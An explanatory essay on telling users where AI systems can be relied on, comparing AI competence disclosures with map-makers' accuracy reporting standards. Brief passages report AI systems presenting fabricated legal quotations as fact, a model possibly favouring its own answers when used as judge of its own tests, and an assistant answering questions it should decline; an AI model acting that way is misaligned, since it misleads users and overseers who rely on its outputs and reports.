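# Telling users where an AI system can and cannot be relied on

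## What a competence boundary is and why users misjudge it

AI systems do some tasks well and others badly, and users usually have to guess which are which. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example of a wrong guess. In a short logic puzzle, Alice, Bob and Claire trade positions in a soccer match, and the question is where Claire ends up. Llama-2, a Meta language model of the kind used in chatbots, answered correctly. People who saw a model solve this puzzle became more confident that it would solve another with the same players and the same kind of trades that asked about Alice, but Llama-2 got that one wrong.

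The Alice puzzle doesn't look any harder, so a user could learn of the difference only by testing the model on many such puzzles or by hearing from someone who had. A disclosure of competence is a statement of which tasks a system does well, which it does badly and which nobody has tested. It usually comes from the people who build or supply the system.

### The terms

Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff an assistant that answers tax questions. Of every 100 questions they ask, 80 are about ordinary domestic income tax, and the assistant gets 78 of those right. The other 20 are about pensions earned abroad, and it gets 12 of those right. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its *local reliability*, meaning how often it is right on one kind of task, is 97.5% on domestic tax and 60% on foreign pensions.

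The *competence boundary* separates the tasks a system performs reliably enough for a given use from those it does not. Its position depends on how the answers will be used as well as how accurate they are. Suppose an accounting firm's system answers 60% of questions about foreign pensions correctly. Those questions fall outside the boundary if the firm sends answers straight to clients and wants at least 95% of them to be right. They may fall inside it if a senior accountant redoes every calculation and only wants a starting point.

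*Reliance* is acting on a system's output, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system. An accountant who copies an assistant's figure into a tax return is relying on the assistant, even if she distrusts it and copies the figure only because she is short of time. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, as when she sends a client the assistant's wrong pension figure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts giving a system a job it should not have. *Under-reliance* is rejecting a right output, as when she discards a correct answer and spends the afternoon working it out again.

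*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. With this assistant, that means accepting the 90 correct answers and rejecting the ten wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that researchers still define and measure it differently. They also point out that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will perform well without relying on it appropriately. For example, an accountant who copies all 100 answers gets 90 right but catches none of the ten errors.

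The remaining terms mainly describe signals of confidence. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so in a well-calibrated system, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well a signal, or a person using it, separates right answers from wrong ones. A signal can have either without the other. If the tax assistant labeled all 100 of its answers "90% sure", the labels would be perfectly calibrated over the 100 answers but useless for finding the ten wrong ones. If it labeled every right answer 70% and every wrong one 60%, the labels would be poorly calibrated, but an accountant who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

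### Two forms of disclosure, two audiences

A supplier can describe the boundary in a *standing document*, written once for a system or version. Examples are a model card (a short published account of a model's intended uses and test results) and a product's instructions for use. The supplier can also build in an *answer-level signal*, which indicates uncertainty about a single answer with, for example, a percentage, a hedge or a highlight over doubtful words. From a standing document, the accounting firm could learn that the assistant answers only 60% of foreign pension questions correctly, but not which 12 of the 20 pension answers are right. For that it would need an answer-level signal that discriminates between right and wrong answers.

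The readers differ too. The firm's partners decide whether to buy the assistant, which questions staff may ask it and who checks the results. They have time to read a ten-page document and can block pension questions. A junior accountant with a client on the phone has a few seconds to decide whether to use the one answer on her screen, and she may never have seen the document. The partners' knowledge helps her only if they pass it on or restrict the tool so that she never meets the problem.

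### Why users do not find the boundary unaided

Working with an AI system may not teach people what it is good for as reliably as working with a colleague or a power tool does. The best-known evidence is an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first reported in 2023 by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Some consultants worked without AI, and others used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with or without a short training in how to prompt it. On 18 realistic consulting tasks within GPT-4's abilities, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. On a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with between 60% and 70% of those with it.

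These were skilled people doing their ordinary work, and nothing showed them which problem GPT-4 would mislead them on. The researchers called the uneven edge of its abilities a "jagged technological frontier". GPT-4 is long out of date, and its particular failures are a poor guide to current systems, but it remains true that the same tool can help on one task and do harm on another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as an economic problem, in which a system's value depends partly on whether users can tell where it is reliable.

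Vafa and colleagues measured how the wrong expectations form. They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked again. The survey collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The changes they did make were consistent enough that a small language model trained on the survey could pick out from the text which pairs would shift people's beliefs, scoring 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

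The researchers then let this trained predictor stand in for people and compared its expectations with the real answers of eight models. For each question, the score was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. (They then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1.) A larger α stands for a more cautious user, who hands over a question only when b is at least α/(1 + α). For a user content with a 50% chance, GPT-4 scored best of the eight, at 0.569. For a user who demands 99%, it came last, at 0.379, behind the much weaker Alpaca at 0.392.

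That gap is narrow, and the beliefs in this step are a predictor's estimates, each based on a single earlier answer. The scores themselves are more informative than the ranking. At the 99% setting, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 implies that people would have given it a better than 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. It made fewer mistakes than the small models, but people could not predict its mistakes any better.

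A stronger model can do worse in use if its successes lead people to rely on it for tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is better by any fixed test. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may reasonably use it for all of mathematics, and will then get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

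Other experiments suggest which assumptions lead to such mistakes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do. They therefore treat a failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that the system is bad in general, which can discourage them from using a system that would have served them well. The same assumptions can thus cause under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

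The evidence on this is mixed. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 US adults each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was only slightly lower when the failures were on easy diagrams than when they were on hard ones ($0.23 against $0.25), and that difference could be chance.

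The odd pattern may have done little harm because the diagrams varied along one visible dimension, which made either pattern easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with a strange boundary if they see it clearly, as they do with calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. They did not vary how clear the pattern was, so this remains a hypothesis, though an encouraging one for anyone writing a disclosure.

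With most AI systems the pattern is much harder to see, because wrong answers look like right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how language models present invented content in the same fluent, confident prose as fact, often with citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in September 2025, a lawyer had used ChatGPT to "enhance" his briefs. Improving prose and quoting past cases accurately can look like parts of one job, but they require different abilities. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and the opposing side apparently failed to notice until the court raised the matter, as a law blog at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reported. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, the lawyer had also run the brief through three other AI systems. He told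 the court that he had not known AI could invent legal authorities, according to CLM, an association for claims and litigation professionals.

The boundary is still not obvious in newer models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models in July on 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. A user who knew only how well Fable 5 wrote code would have had no reason to expect such a low score. Models released since then may do better on these problems.

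*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) describes asking several models for a small web application for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces but filled it with illegal positions. The paper's explanation is that AI improves where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. If that is correct, the competence boundary depends on the supply of data, which users cannot see, and human intuition about difficulty will remain a poor guide to where the boundary lies.

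### When an answer is always available

A user who cannot tell whether an answer is right can still safely admit not knowing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. All participants saw the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Had its advice been good, following it would have been sensible rather than a sign of over-reliance.

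In three of the experiments, some participants also played for money. They gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined, first without AI and then with it.

| Experiment | Participants | How the AI advice arrived | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
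| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | On request, pre-recorded | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request, pre-recorded | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, with a reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

Without money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Besides filling gaps, the AI's advice replaced correct answers that people would otherwise have given. Confidence, measured only in experiment 2, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. Putting money at stake made people ask for advice slightly less often and answer more questions correctly, but it restored only a small part of their willingness to decline to answer.

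The questions were trivia with ten-cent stakes, and the model was wrong nearly every time, unlike the systems most people use. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right. Their participants also had no information about where the model was weak. A line on the screen saying the model was unreliable on visual details in films might have changed the result, or participants might have read it and taken the advice anyway. Anyone who writes a disclosure faces the same uncertainty about what it must say and whether it will change what people do.

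## How map-makers report what a map gets wrong

Map-makers have been deciding what to tell users about errors for far longer than AI suppliers. In the United States, they began with a pass/fail rule, found that users learned very little from it, and replaced it with a report that describes several kinds of error separately.

### The rule of 1947

The US Bureau of the Budget issued the *United States National Map Accuracy Standards* in 1941 and last revised them in 1947. Surveyors test a map by comparing points on it with the same points in a more accurate survey. On maps at a scale of 1:20,000 or smaller, at most 10% of the tested points may be off by more than 1/50 of an inch on the printed sheet. At 1:24,000, the scale of many US topographic maps, that is 40 feet on the ground. On maps at larger scales, which show a smaller area in more detail, the limit is 1/30 of an inch. At most 10%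 of tested elevations may be wrong by more than half the interval between contour lines.

A map that meets the limits carries the sentence "This map complies with National Map Accuracy Standards." If a map fails, its publisher leaves the sentence out.

An engineer who reads that sentence while planning a pipeline does not learn how large the typical error is, or how far out the worst 10% of points are. She also can't be sure that anyone tested her map, because the producer decides which maps to test and how thoroughly. According to Veregin's textbook chapter *Data quality parameters*, agencies mostly relied on methods they knew to be accurate enough, with limited testing. The limits also cover only well-defined points, such as road junctions and survey monuments. Forest edges and soil boundaries are exempt, so a map can comply even if its forest edges are several hundred feet out.

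In *Obtaining Information on Quality of Digital Data*, a 1986 conference paper, Chrisman argues that map producers had no incentive to test their maps because they never had to publish the results. Some major US map series had gone decades without a test, although the methods of making them had changed many times. Chrisman also argues that any single threshold strict enough to keep out bad maps will reject some that are good enough for particular uses. At 1:24,000, a map fails if a fifth of its points are 50 feet off, which would hardly matter to a hiker, but passes with errors of 35 feet, which may be far too much for a pipeline.

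### From a verdict to a report

By the early 1980s, US agencies were building map databases and wanted to exchange them. *Issues in Digital Cartographic Data Standards* (Moellering, 1982) describes how the US Geological Survey (USGS) took on developing common standards. A professional body, the American Congress on Surveying and Mapping, formed a national committee to draft them, which Moellering chaired.

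An error limit in fractions of an inch on paper means little for a file that people can display at any scale. Computers also made it easy to overlay two datasets without knowing how accurate either was. A handbook from MnGeo, Minnesota's state mapping office, describes a project that plotted facilities located by GPS on a digital base map and found some of them in the middle of lakes. The GPS receivers were accurate only to within 300 feet, while the map, which came from a 1:100,000 paper sheet, was accurate to within 167 feet, though most people would blame the map. Neither dataset came with any information about its accuracy.

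The committee's full proposal appeared in 1987 as *A draft proposed standard for digital cartographic data*, which Moellering edited. Under it, producers would publish a quality report with five parts. Servigne, Lesage and Libourel list them in *Quality components and metadata*: lineage, positional accuracy, attribute accuracy, logical consistency and completeness. The US government adopted the resulting Spatial Data Transfer Standard in 1992.

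The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed with *Geographic information — Quality principles* (ISO 19113, 2002), which set out the general approach. ISO 19114 (2003) and ISO 19138 (2006) added procedures and measures. In 2013 ISO merged all three into ISO 19157, and in 2023 it replaced that standard with ISO 19157-1 and moved the individual measures to a separate register. During this last revision, Ariza López, Barreira González and colleagues proposed changes in *Geospatial data quality (ISO 19157-1)* (2020) and noted that the 1987 elements were still in use almost unchanged. ISO now calls attribute accuracy "thematic quality", treats time as a separate element and takes its definition of lineage from its standard for metadata (information about a dataset).

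### What the elements measure

*Completeness* describes how far a dataset leaves out things that belong in it or includes things that do not. Veregin's example is a database of the Minnesota buildings on the National Register of Historic Places in 1995. It would have errors of *omission* if it covered only one county or only houses, and errors of *commission* if it included buildings in Wisconsin or buildings that joined the Register in 1996.

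Suppose such a database should list 200 Minnesota buildings. It has 200 entries, but 180 are correct and 20 are buildings in Wisconsin. Then 20 of the 200 Minnesota buildings are missing, an omission rate of 10%, and 20 of the 200 entries do not belong, a commission rate of 10%. Counting the entries would not reveal either error, because the total is correct.

A producer can calculate these rates only by comparing the database with a specification, which states what the database should contain. If the specification covers only houses, a missing courthouse does not count as an omission, even though the database would be useless to someone planning a tour of courthouses. Veregin therefore separates *data completeness*, which is how well the data match the specification, from *model completeness*, which is whether the specification covers what a particular user needs. Because model completeness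 depends on the use, a producer cannot measure it once for all users, as is possible with data completeness.

*Attribute accuracy* is whether the descriptions of things are right, such as the number of lanes on a road or the type of land cover. To test land cover, a producer picks sample points, finds out what is really there and sets the results out in an error matrix. Here is an invented one for 200 points:

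| | Really forest | Really wetland |
|---|---|---|
| Map shows forest | 90 | 30 |
| Map shows wetland | 10 | 70 |

The map is right at 160 of the 200 points, or 80%. But it shows 30 of the 100 wetland points as forest, and only 10 of the 100 forest points as wetland. A builder who wants to avoid wetland should look along the top row. The map shows 120 points as forest, and 30 of them are wetland, so a site marked as forest has a one in four chance of being wetland. The 80% would have misled her, like the tax assistant's average accuracy in the previous section.

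*Logical consistency* means that the data do not contradict themselves. Software can check that roads meet only where they should, that boundaries close and that no entry puts a Lincoln County in Delaware, which has no county of that name. These tests need no outside source, but they prove less than the others because, as Veregin points out, data can be free of contradictions and still be wrong.

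Errors in time are easy to confuse with errors of description. Veregin imagines a database dated 1992 that shows a two-lane road, although the road became a four-lane highway in late 1991. Either the number of lanes is wrong or the date is. A database that correctly describes the roads of 1992 is accurate for its date but no longer current, though a historian may not need current data.

*Lineage* is the record of the sources a dataset came from and what its makers did to them. The US Forest Service's *Data Quality Information* reproduces what the Spatial Data Transfer Standard requires here. Producers must describe the source material and every transformation on the way to the final file. They must date each source by when it matched the ground, and may use its publication date only if they don't know that and say so. When they merge several sources, a reader must be able to find out which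 one each item came from. An invented lineage statement for a county road map might read:

> The county traced roads in the western townships from aerial photographs taken in April 2019. It digitized roads in the eastern townships from its 1998 paper map, which it had last checked on the ground in 1996. It converted the older coordinates from the 1927 to the 1983 North American reference system. In 2021 it added the new bypass from the contractor's drawings but did not survey the finished road. Each road has a code for its source.

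Although this statement includes no error rate, someone planning ambulance routes can tell from it that the map probably lacks eastern roads built after 1996 and may show the bypass slightly out of place. Servigne and colleagues note that lineage is hardest to compile when data have many sources and transformations, which is also when users need it most.

Map-makers call the quality of a quality report *metaquality*. Servigne and colleagues say that a producer should give the date and method of each test and the part of the data it covered. In the invented county, users could infer little about roads in the east from an accuracy figure based on check points in the west.

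### Testing positions

*Positional accuracy* is how close recorded positions are to true ones. Chrisman lists four ways to assess any kind of accuracy, from least to most rigorous. A producer can reason from the known errors of each production step, look for agreement among repeated measurements, compare the result with the source material, or test it against an independent and more accurate source.

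The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Geospatial Positioning Accuracy Standards Part 3* (1998), which sets out the National Standard for Spatial Data Accuracy (NSSDA), explains how to run the last kind of test and report the result. The producer picks at least 20 well-defined check points, spread over the area to reflect where errors are likely. It then finds their positions from a source it did not use to make the map, and measures the map's error at each point in the x (east–west) and y (north–south) directions.

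The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error. The producer calculates it for each direction and combines the two:

RMSE_r = √(RMSE_x² + RMSE_y²)

If the errors in the two directions are equal, the figure to report is

horizontal accuracy at 95% = 1.7308 × RMSE_r

The factor 1.7308 is derived by assuming that the errors in x and y are independent, normally distributed with the same standard deviation s, and free of systematic shift. The share of points within a distance R of their true position is then 1 − exp(−R²/2s²), which reaches 95% when R is 2.4477s. RMSE_r is √2 × s, so the factor is 2.4477/√2 = 1.7308. With an RMSE of 1.0 m in each direction, RMSE_r is 1.41 m and the label reads "Tested 2.45 meters horizontal accuracy at 95% confidence level." When the RMSEs in the two directions differ moderately, the producer multiplies their average by 2.4477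 instead.

The Federal Geographic Data Committee gives a real example, a 1:24,000 map of Crider, Kentucky, checked at 25 points, most of them road junctions. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 13.28 feet in x and 15.04 feet in y, which gave an RMSE_r of 20.07 feet and a reported accuracy of 35 feet at 95% confidence. One point was off by more than that, at 42.72 feet. The map would also have passed the 1947 rule, because only that point exceeded the rule's 40-foot limit. By the committee's conversion, a map that only just met the 1947 rule would have an accuracy of about 46 feet at 95% confidence, but it would have carried the same statement of compliance as the Crider map.

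The committee's table shows that the mapped points lie on average about four feet too far east and six feet too far north. The 35-foot figure omits this shift because squaring the errors removes their direction, as Veregin notes of RMSE in general. A reader who sees only that figure can't detect the shift or correct for it.

Two of the NSSDA's reporting rules matter as much as the formula. First, a producer that has not run the test, but has followed methods known to give a certain accuracy, must write "Compiled to meet" instead of "Tested". Readers can then tell whether the accuracy was measured or only expected, and an AI disclosure needs to make the same distinction. Second, if parts of a dataset differ in accuracy and the producer can tell them apart, it must report a figure for each. If it can't tell them apart and has not tested the combined data, it must report the figure for the least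 accurate part.

The American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS), a professional body for people who map from aerial and satellite images, has since dropped the 95% figure and kept only the RMSE. It said in the second edition of its standards (ASPRS, 2023) that having two numbers for the same accuracy confused producers and users. ASPRS (2024) kept this change in a revised version, and the USGS's *Adopt updated accuracy standards* brought the agency's specification for lidar, or laser mapping from the air, into line with the new edition.

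Under the new rule, the map with 1.0 m of error in each direction gets a figure of 1.41 m rather than 2.45 m, although the map itself has not changed. If errors are normally distributed, 95% of points lie within the old figure but only about 63% within the new one, so a reader who takes the new figure as a limit on the error will be wrong for more than a third of points. ASPRS considers RMSE well understood by users, but its summary of the changes cites experience, not a test of how readers interpret the number.

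ASPRS also raised the minimum number of check points from 20 to 30. It traces the old minimum to the 1947 standards, though those standards contain no such number, and justifies the new one by the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. But the theorem doesn't include a minimum sample size, and 30 is a textbook rule of thumb. The extra points improve precision modestly. If errors are normally distributed, the standard error of the reported figure falls from about 11% of its value to 9%.

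Another change deals with errors in the check points. As maps improve, the survey used to test them may be only slightly more accurate than the map, so ASPRS now requires producers to count the survey's error as well. Leaving it out would overstate how accurate the map has been shown to be. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if a map differs from the check points by 4 cm and the check points have an error of 3 cm, the combined figure is 5 cm.

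### Truth in labelling

A dataset with errors of 500 feet can comply with the National Standard for Spatial Data Accuracy (NSSDA) if its producer tests it properly and reports 500 feet. The Federal Geographic Data Committee sets no accuracy threshold. ISO's *Geographic information — Data quality* (2022), the final draft of ISO 19157-1, also sets none and leaves minimum levels to the specifications for particular products. Minnesota requires producers to report accuracy by the NSSDA method but, as the Minnesota Geospatial Advisory Council's *Positional Accuracy Measuring Reporting Standard* explains, does not require any particular result.

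Chrisman, who served on the 1982 committee, calls this approach *truth in labelling* and compares it to the laws that made food companies list their ingredients. The approach rests on the principle of *fitness for use*, under which the producer reports the data's quality and the user judges whether it is good enough for the purpose.

The main argument for this division of work is that producers of digital data cannot foresee all the uses people will find for them. Chrisman argues that misuse comes less from poor data than from users not knowing how good the data are. Stricter standards would not help much, because an agency on a fixed budget would map less ground, and other agencies would then map the missing areas to looser standards. A reported figure also lets readers apply their own thresholds. Someone who knows that the Crider map is accurate to 35 feet can decide that it is good enough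 for hiking but not for a pipeline. They could not work out that figure from a statement that the map "complies" with a standard.

Chrisman also expected openness to improve the data, because producers who had to show their methods to other professionals would want to avoid embarrassment, and customers could go elsewhere.

Chrisman thought such reports would not cost too much, because producers already had most of the information. In a trial for the committee, contractors for the telephone company Bell South wrote an adequate quality report on a finished mapping project at little extra cost, and their main difficulty was the writing. The National Ocean Service, which charted US waters, already kept a report of 40 or 50 pages on each survey of the seabed. But both had kept good records before anyone asked for a quality report, so these cases are weak evidence of what reports would cost producers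 who had not.

### Whether users can do the judging

Fitness for use leaves the hardest part of the work to the user, who may never open the report or may not understand it. Chrisman conceded in 1986 that users would need considerable education before they could understand test results. About a decade later, Veregin wrote that the Spatial Data Transfer Standard produced so much information that users might struggle to tell whether data suited their purpose, and that researchers had made almost no progress on rules to help them. Servigne and colleagues write that fitness for use is difficult to evaluate from the standard quality elements. In *Rethinking Spatial Data Quality*, Podobnikar adds that people's impressions of a dataset's quality often differ from its measured quality.

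Ariza López and colleagues describe a similar "quality immaturity" among users, producers and the brokers between them. They point out that Google Earth and OpenStreetMap became very popular although nobody had quantified their quality. ISO 19157 offered about 80 measures, which made datasets hard to compare. Many practitioners who knew the ISO metadata standard also had no access to the separate document that defined the measures.

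These are mostly experts' impressions. The firmer evidence is about what producers publish. Ariza López and colleagues report an April 2018 check of the websites of 19 national mapping agencies in the Americas. Eleven published metadata, and only one gave any quality information beyond lineage. An earlier analysis of an international data portal found that most datasets had no quality indicators, and the rest rarely went beyond positional accuracy.

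This evidence weakens the complaint that users ignore quality reports, since in most of these cases they had none to read. It also counts against Chrisman's hope that openness would push producers to do better. More than 30 years after his paper, most agencies in the sample still gave users no quality reports, so poor results could not embarrass them into improving. However, national mapping agencies face little competition, and a commercial supplier might behave differently if its customers asked for accuracy figures.

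Chrisman replied to the objection by arguing that if test results are hard to understand, that is a reason to educate users, not to stop testing. Veregin argues against going back to pass/fail because any one test will be too lax for some uses and needlessly strict and expensive for others. Ariza López and colleagues would rather make the reports easier to produce and use by improving the software for writing metadata, letting users add feedback, and limiting the addition of new measures. Servigne and colleagues suggest tests designed for a particular application, or notes from users who know it well.

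A more practical answer is to have someone qualified judge the data for its users. The national standard sets no accuracy thresholds, but the Federal Geographic Data Committee encourages agencies to set their own in product specifications and contracts. A county that buys road data for its ambulances can have a surveyor read the quality report, set a maximum error and reject data that exceed it. The drivers then never need to see an RMSE. This arrangement depends on the surveyor understanding the drivers' work and on nobody later using the same data for something else.

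This arrangement still needs the producer's full report, because the surveyor has to know the actual error before she can apply a threshold to it. The arrangement is less help to people who must judge quickly and for themselves, such as a sailor choosing a channel. For sailors, chart-makers have reduced the quality report to a few grades of confidence marked on the chart.

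## Choosing what an AI disclosure must state

The supplier of the accounting firm's tax assistant could try to fill in the headings of a map's quality report for its own product. Map-makers have already done this for some AI training data. ISO's *Geographic information — Training data markup language for artificial intelligence* (2025) applies the map standards' quality elements and lineage record to labeled satellite and aerial images used to train AI models. Producers can record errors in the labels, how representative the images are, and who labeled them and how. The reason, according to a draft of the standard (ISO, 2024), is that mislabeled or unbalanced training data can make a model perform worse. But the standard does not cover whether the finished model's answers are right.

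Other papers borrow the idea of a map but not the quality elements. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* treats a system's reliability across tasks as a map that users cannot see. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) charts a model's ancestry and builds on earlier kinds of AI documentation. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish a model's strengths and weaknesses task by task.

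This table adapts the whole list to an AI system's answers, which nobody seems to have done before. The sample sentences describe an invented version of the tax assistant.

| Map element | What the AI disclosure states | A sentence the supplier could write | Published or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Which tasks in the declared scope the supplier tested, which the system cannot do (omission), and which it answers though it should abstain (commission) | "We tested 9 of the 12 kinds of question in scope; the assistant cannot read scanned forms, and it answers inheritance tax questions that it should decline." | New |
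| Positional accuracy | The size of errors against a trusted reference | "On 200 returns that two accountants had also prepared, 190 of the assistant's figures matched theirs to the dollar, and the largest error was $10,000." | New as a comparison |
| Attribute accuracy | Right and wrong answers by category | "The assistant answered 78 of 80 questions on domestic income tax correctly, but only 12 of 20 on foreign pensions." | Partly published, by Morris and colleagues |
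| Logical consistency | Whether the system gives the same answer to the same question reworded | "We asked 50 questions in three wordings each, and for 43 of them all three answers agreed." | New as a comparison |
| Temporal quality | The version and the date its knowledge ends | "These results are for version 3.2, tested in September 2026, whose information on tax law ends in January 2026." | New as a comparison |
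| Lineage | Where the model, its data, its tools and its test results came from | "The assistant uses another company's language model, whose training data we do not know; it takes tax rates from official tables, and outside accountants wrote and marked our test." | Mostly published, by Hong and colleagues |

In the rows marked "new as a comparison", only the link to a map element is new, because AI developers already measure errors in figures, reword questions and number their versions.

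### What each element contributes

To check for completeness, the supplier compares the questions the assistant answers with the questions it should answer. Scanned forms are in scope, so failing to read them is an omission. An accountant who uploads one gets an error message and notices the failure at once. If she asks about inheritance tax, the assistant should decline, but it gives her a figure that looks like any other. This is an error of commission, and disclosing such errors is more urgent because users are less likely to notice them.

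Whether an assistant's answer is an error of commission also depends on how it is used, unlike a Wisconsin building in a Minnesota database, which is an error for any use. For a firm that sends answers straight to clients, all the assistant's answers on foreign pensions are errors of commission, even the correct ones, because it should have declined the whole category. A firm that checks every calculation may find them all acceptable. The supplier can't settle this for both firms, but it can report how often the assistant answers and how often it is right, and let each firm apply its own threshold.

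Positional accuracy can be applied to AI answers only when they are quantities. ISO's definition of accuracy lets testers treat an accepted reference value as the true value. For a tax return, this could be a figure that two accountants agree on. There is no such reference value for a letter advising a client whether to retire abroad.

The map-makers' formula fits less well than their definition. It assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, but an assistant may be exactly right on 19 returns and wrong by $10,000 on the twentieth. The root-mean-square error is then $2,236. Multiplying by 1.96, the factor for normal errors in a single quantity, gives a 95% figure of $4,383. A reader would expect many small errors and hardly any above $4,383, but the only error is $10,000. The share of exact answers and the size of the largest errors would be more useful.

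For attribute accuracy, Morris and colleagues offer the closest published model, which they call a *jaggedness profile*. They compare a model's score on each task with human scores:

z = (x − μ)/σ

where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap z, for example at 3 and −3, so that one superhuman result does not swamp the rest. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so z is 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, and z is −1.02.

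Such a profile helps compare models, but it doesn't locate the competence boundary for the accounting firm. An assistant could do better than most people on foreign pensions and still be wrong too often for the firm to send its answers to clients. Morris and colleagues also propose a *jaggedness index*, the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on these two tasks. As they acknowledge, a single number loses detail. A system that is equally bad at everything gets the best possible score, 0, and the index doesn't show which tasks to avoid.

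Like map-makers, the supplier can test logical consistency without knowing the right answers. The test has the same weakness in both cases, since an assistant that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question passes. Testing is harder for AI because a language model produces each answer on request, so testers can only check a sample, whereas software can check every boundary in a finished map database. The sample is still worth taking, because a junior accountant who gets two conflicting answers to one question knows that at least one is wrong.

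For temporal quality, a disclosure needs at least the date the system's information ends and the date it was tested. An assistant whose information ends in January 2026 can state the law correctly as of that month and still mislead a client in December. The test date should come with the version tested, because a new version can change what the system does reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, well below the human average, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, above that average. A user who still relied on the older result would have avoided the newer model for work it did better than most people.

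### Lineage in practice

Hong and colleagues have done the most detailed work on lineage. They used public technical reports to trace by hand which datasets, websites, tests and other models each of 15 model families depended on. They recorded 2,778 dependencies of 13 kinds, including training on data, filtering data with a model and using one model to grade another. Some chains of dependencies were nine steps long.

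Two examples show why a supplier should look beyond its immediate data sources. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had invented, because its training data included text from the web that Claude 3 had generated. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided directly using Meta's Llama models because of the Llama license, but one of their data sources drew on another that contained prompts rewritten by Llama 3.1.

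A disclosure should also state who or what graded the test, because a model may favor its own answers. Hong and colleagues found that Google had evaluated Gemini 2.5 on two tests in which the same model acted as judge. For the tax assistant, a reader would want to know whether outside accountants or the assistant itself judged 78 of the 80 answers correct.

Hong and colleagues record a source as unknown when the developer has not named it, which happened in 14 of the 15 cases. Their map of OLMo 3 contains 681 items and their map of GPT-4 only 38, largely because developers of closed models disclose less. A short lineage statement therefore doesn't show that a system is simple. A long one may tell a reader where to be suspicious, but it doesn't measure competence. For example, an accountant who learns that the assistant takes its rates from official tables still has to find out how often it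 picks the wrong row.

### Where the comparison with maps fails

A map's producer starts from a product specification, which describes everything of interest in the area the map covers (ISO calls this the *universe of discourse*). The producer can then send someone to inspect the area. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of tasks, so nobody can calculate what share of them its supplier has tested.

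Morris and colleagues consider three ways to make a list and find drawbacks in each. Psychologists' categories of mental ability would give ten to twenty headings, few enough for a model card, but it is unclear whether a high score for, say, memory means a model will do well at real work. Practical skills would mean more to users, but the US government's occupational database, O*NET, has 232 work activities, its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills, and any shorter selection would be partly arbitrary. A list based on what people currently use AI for would always be out of date.

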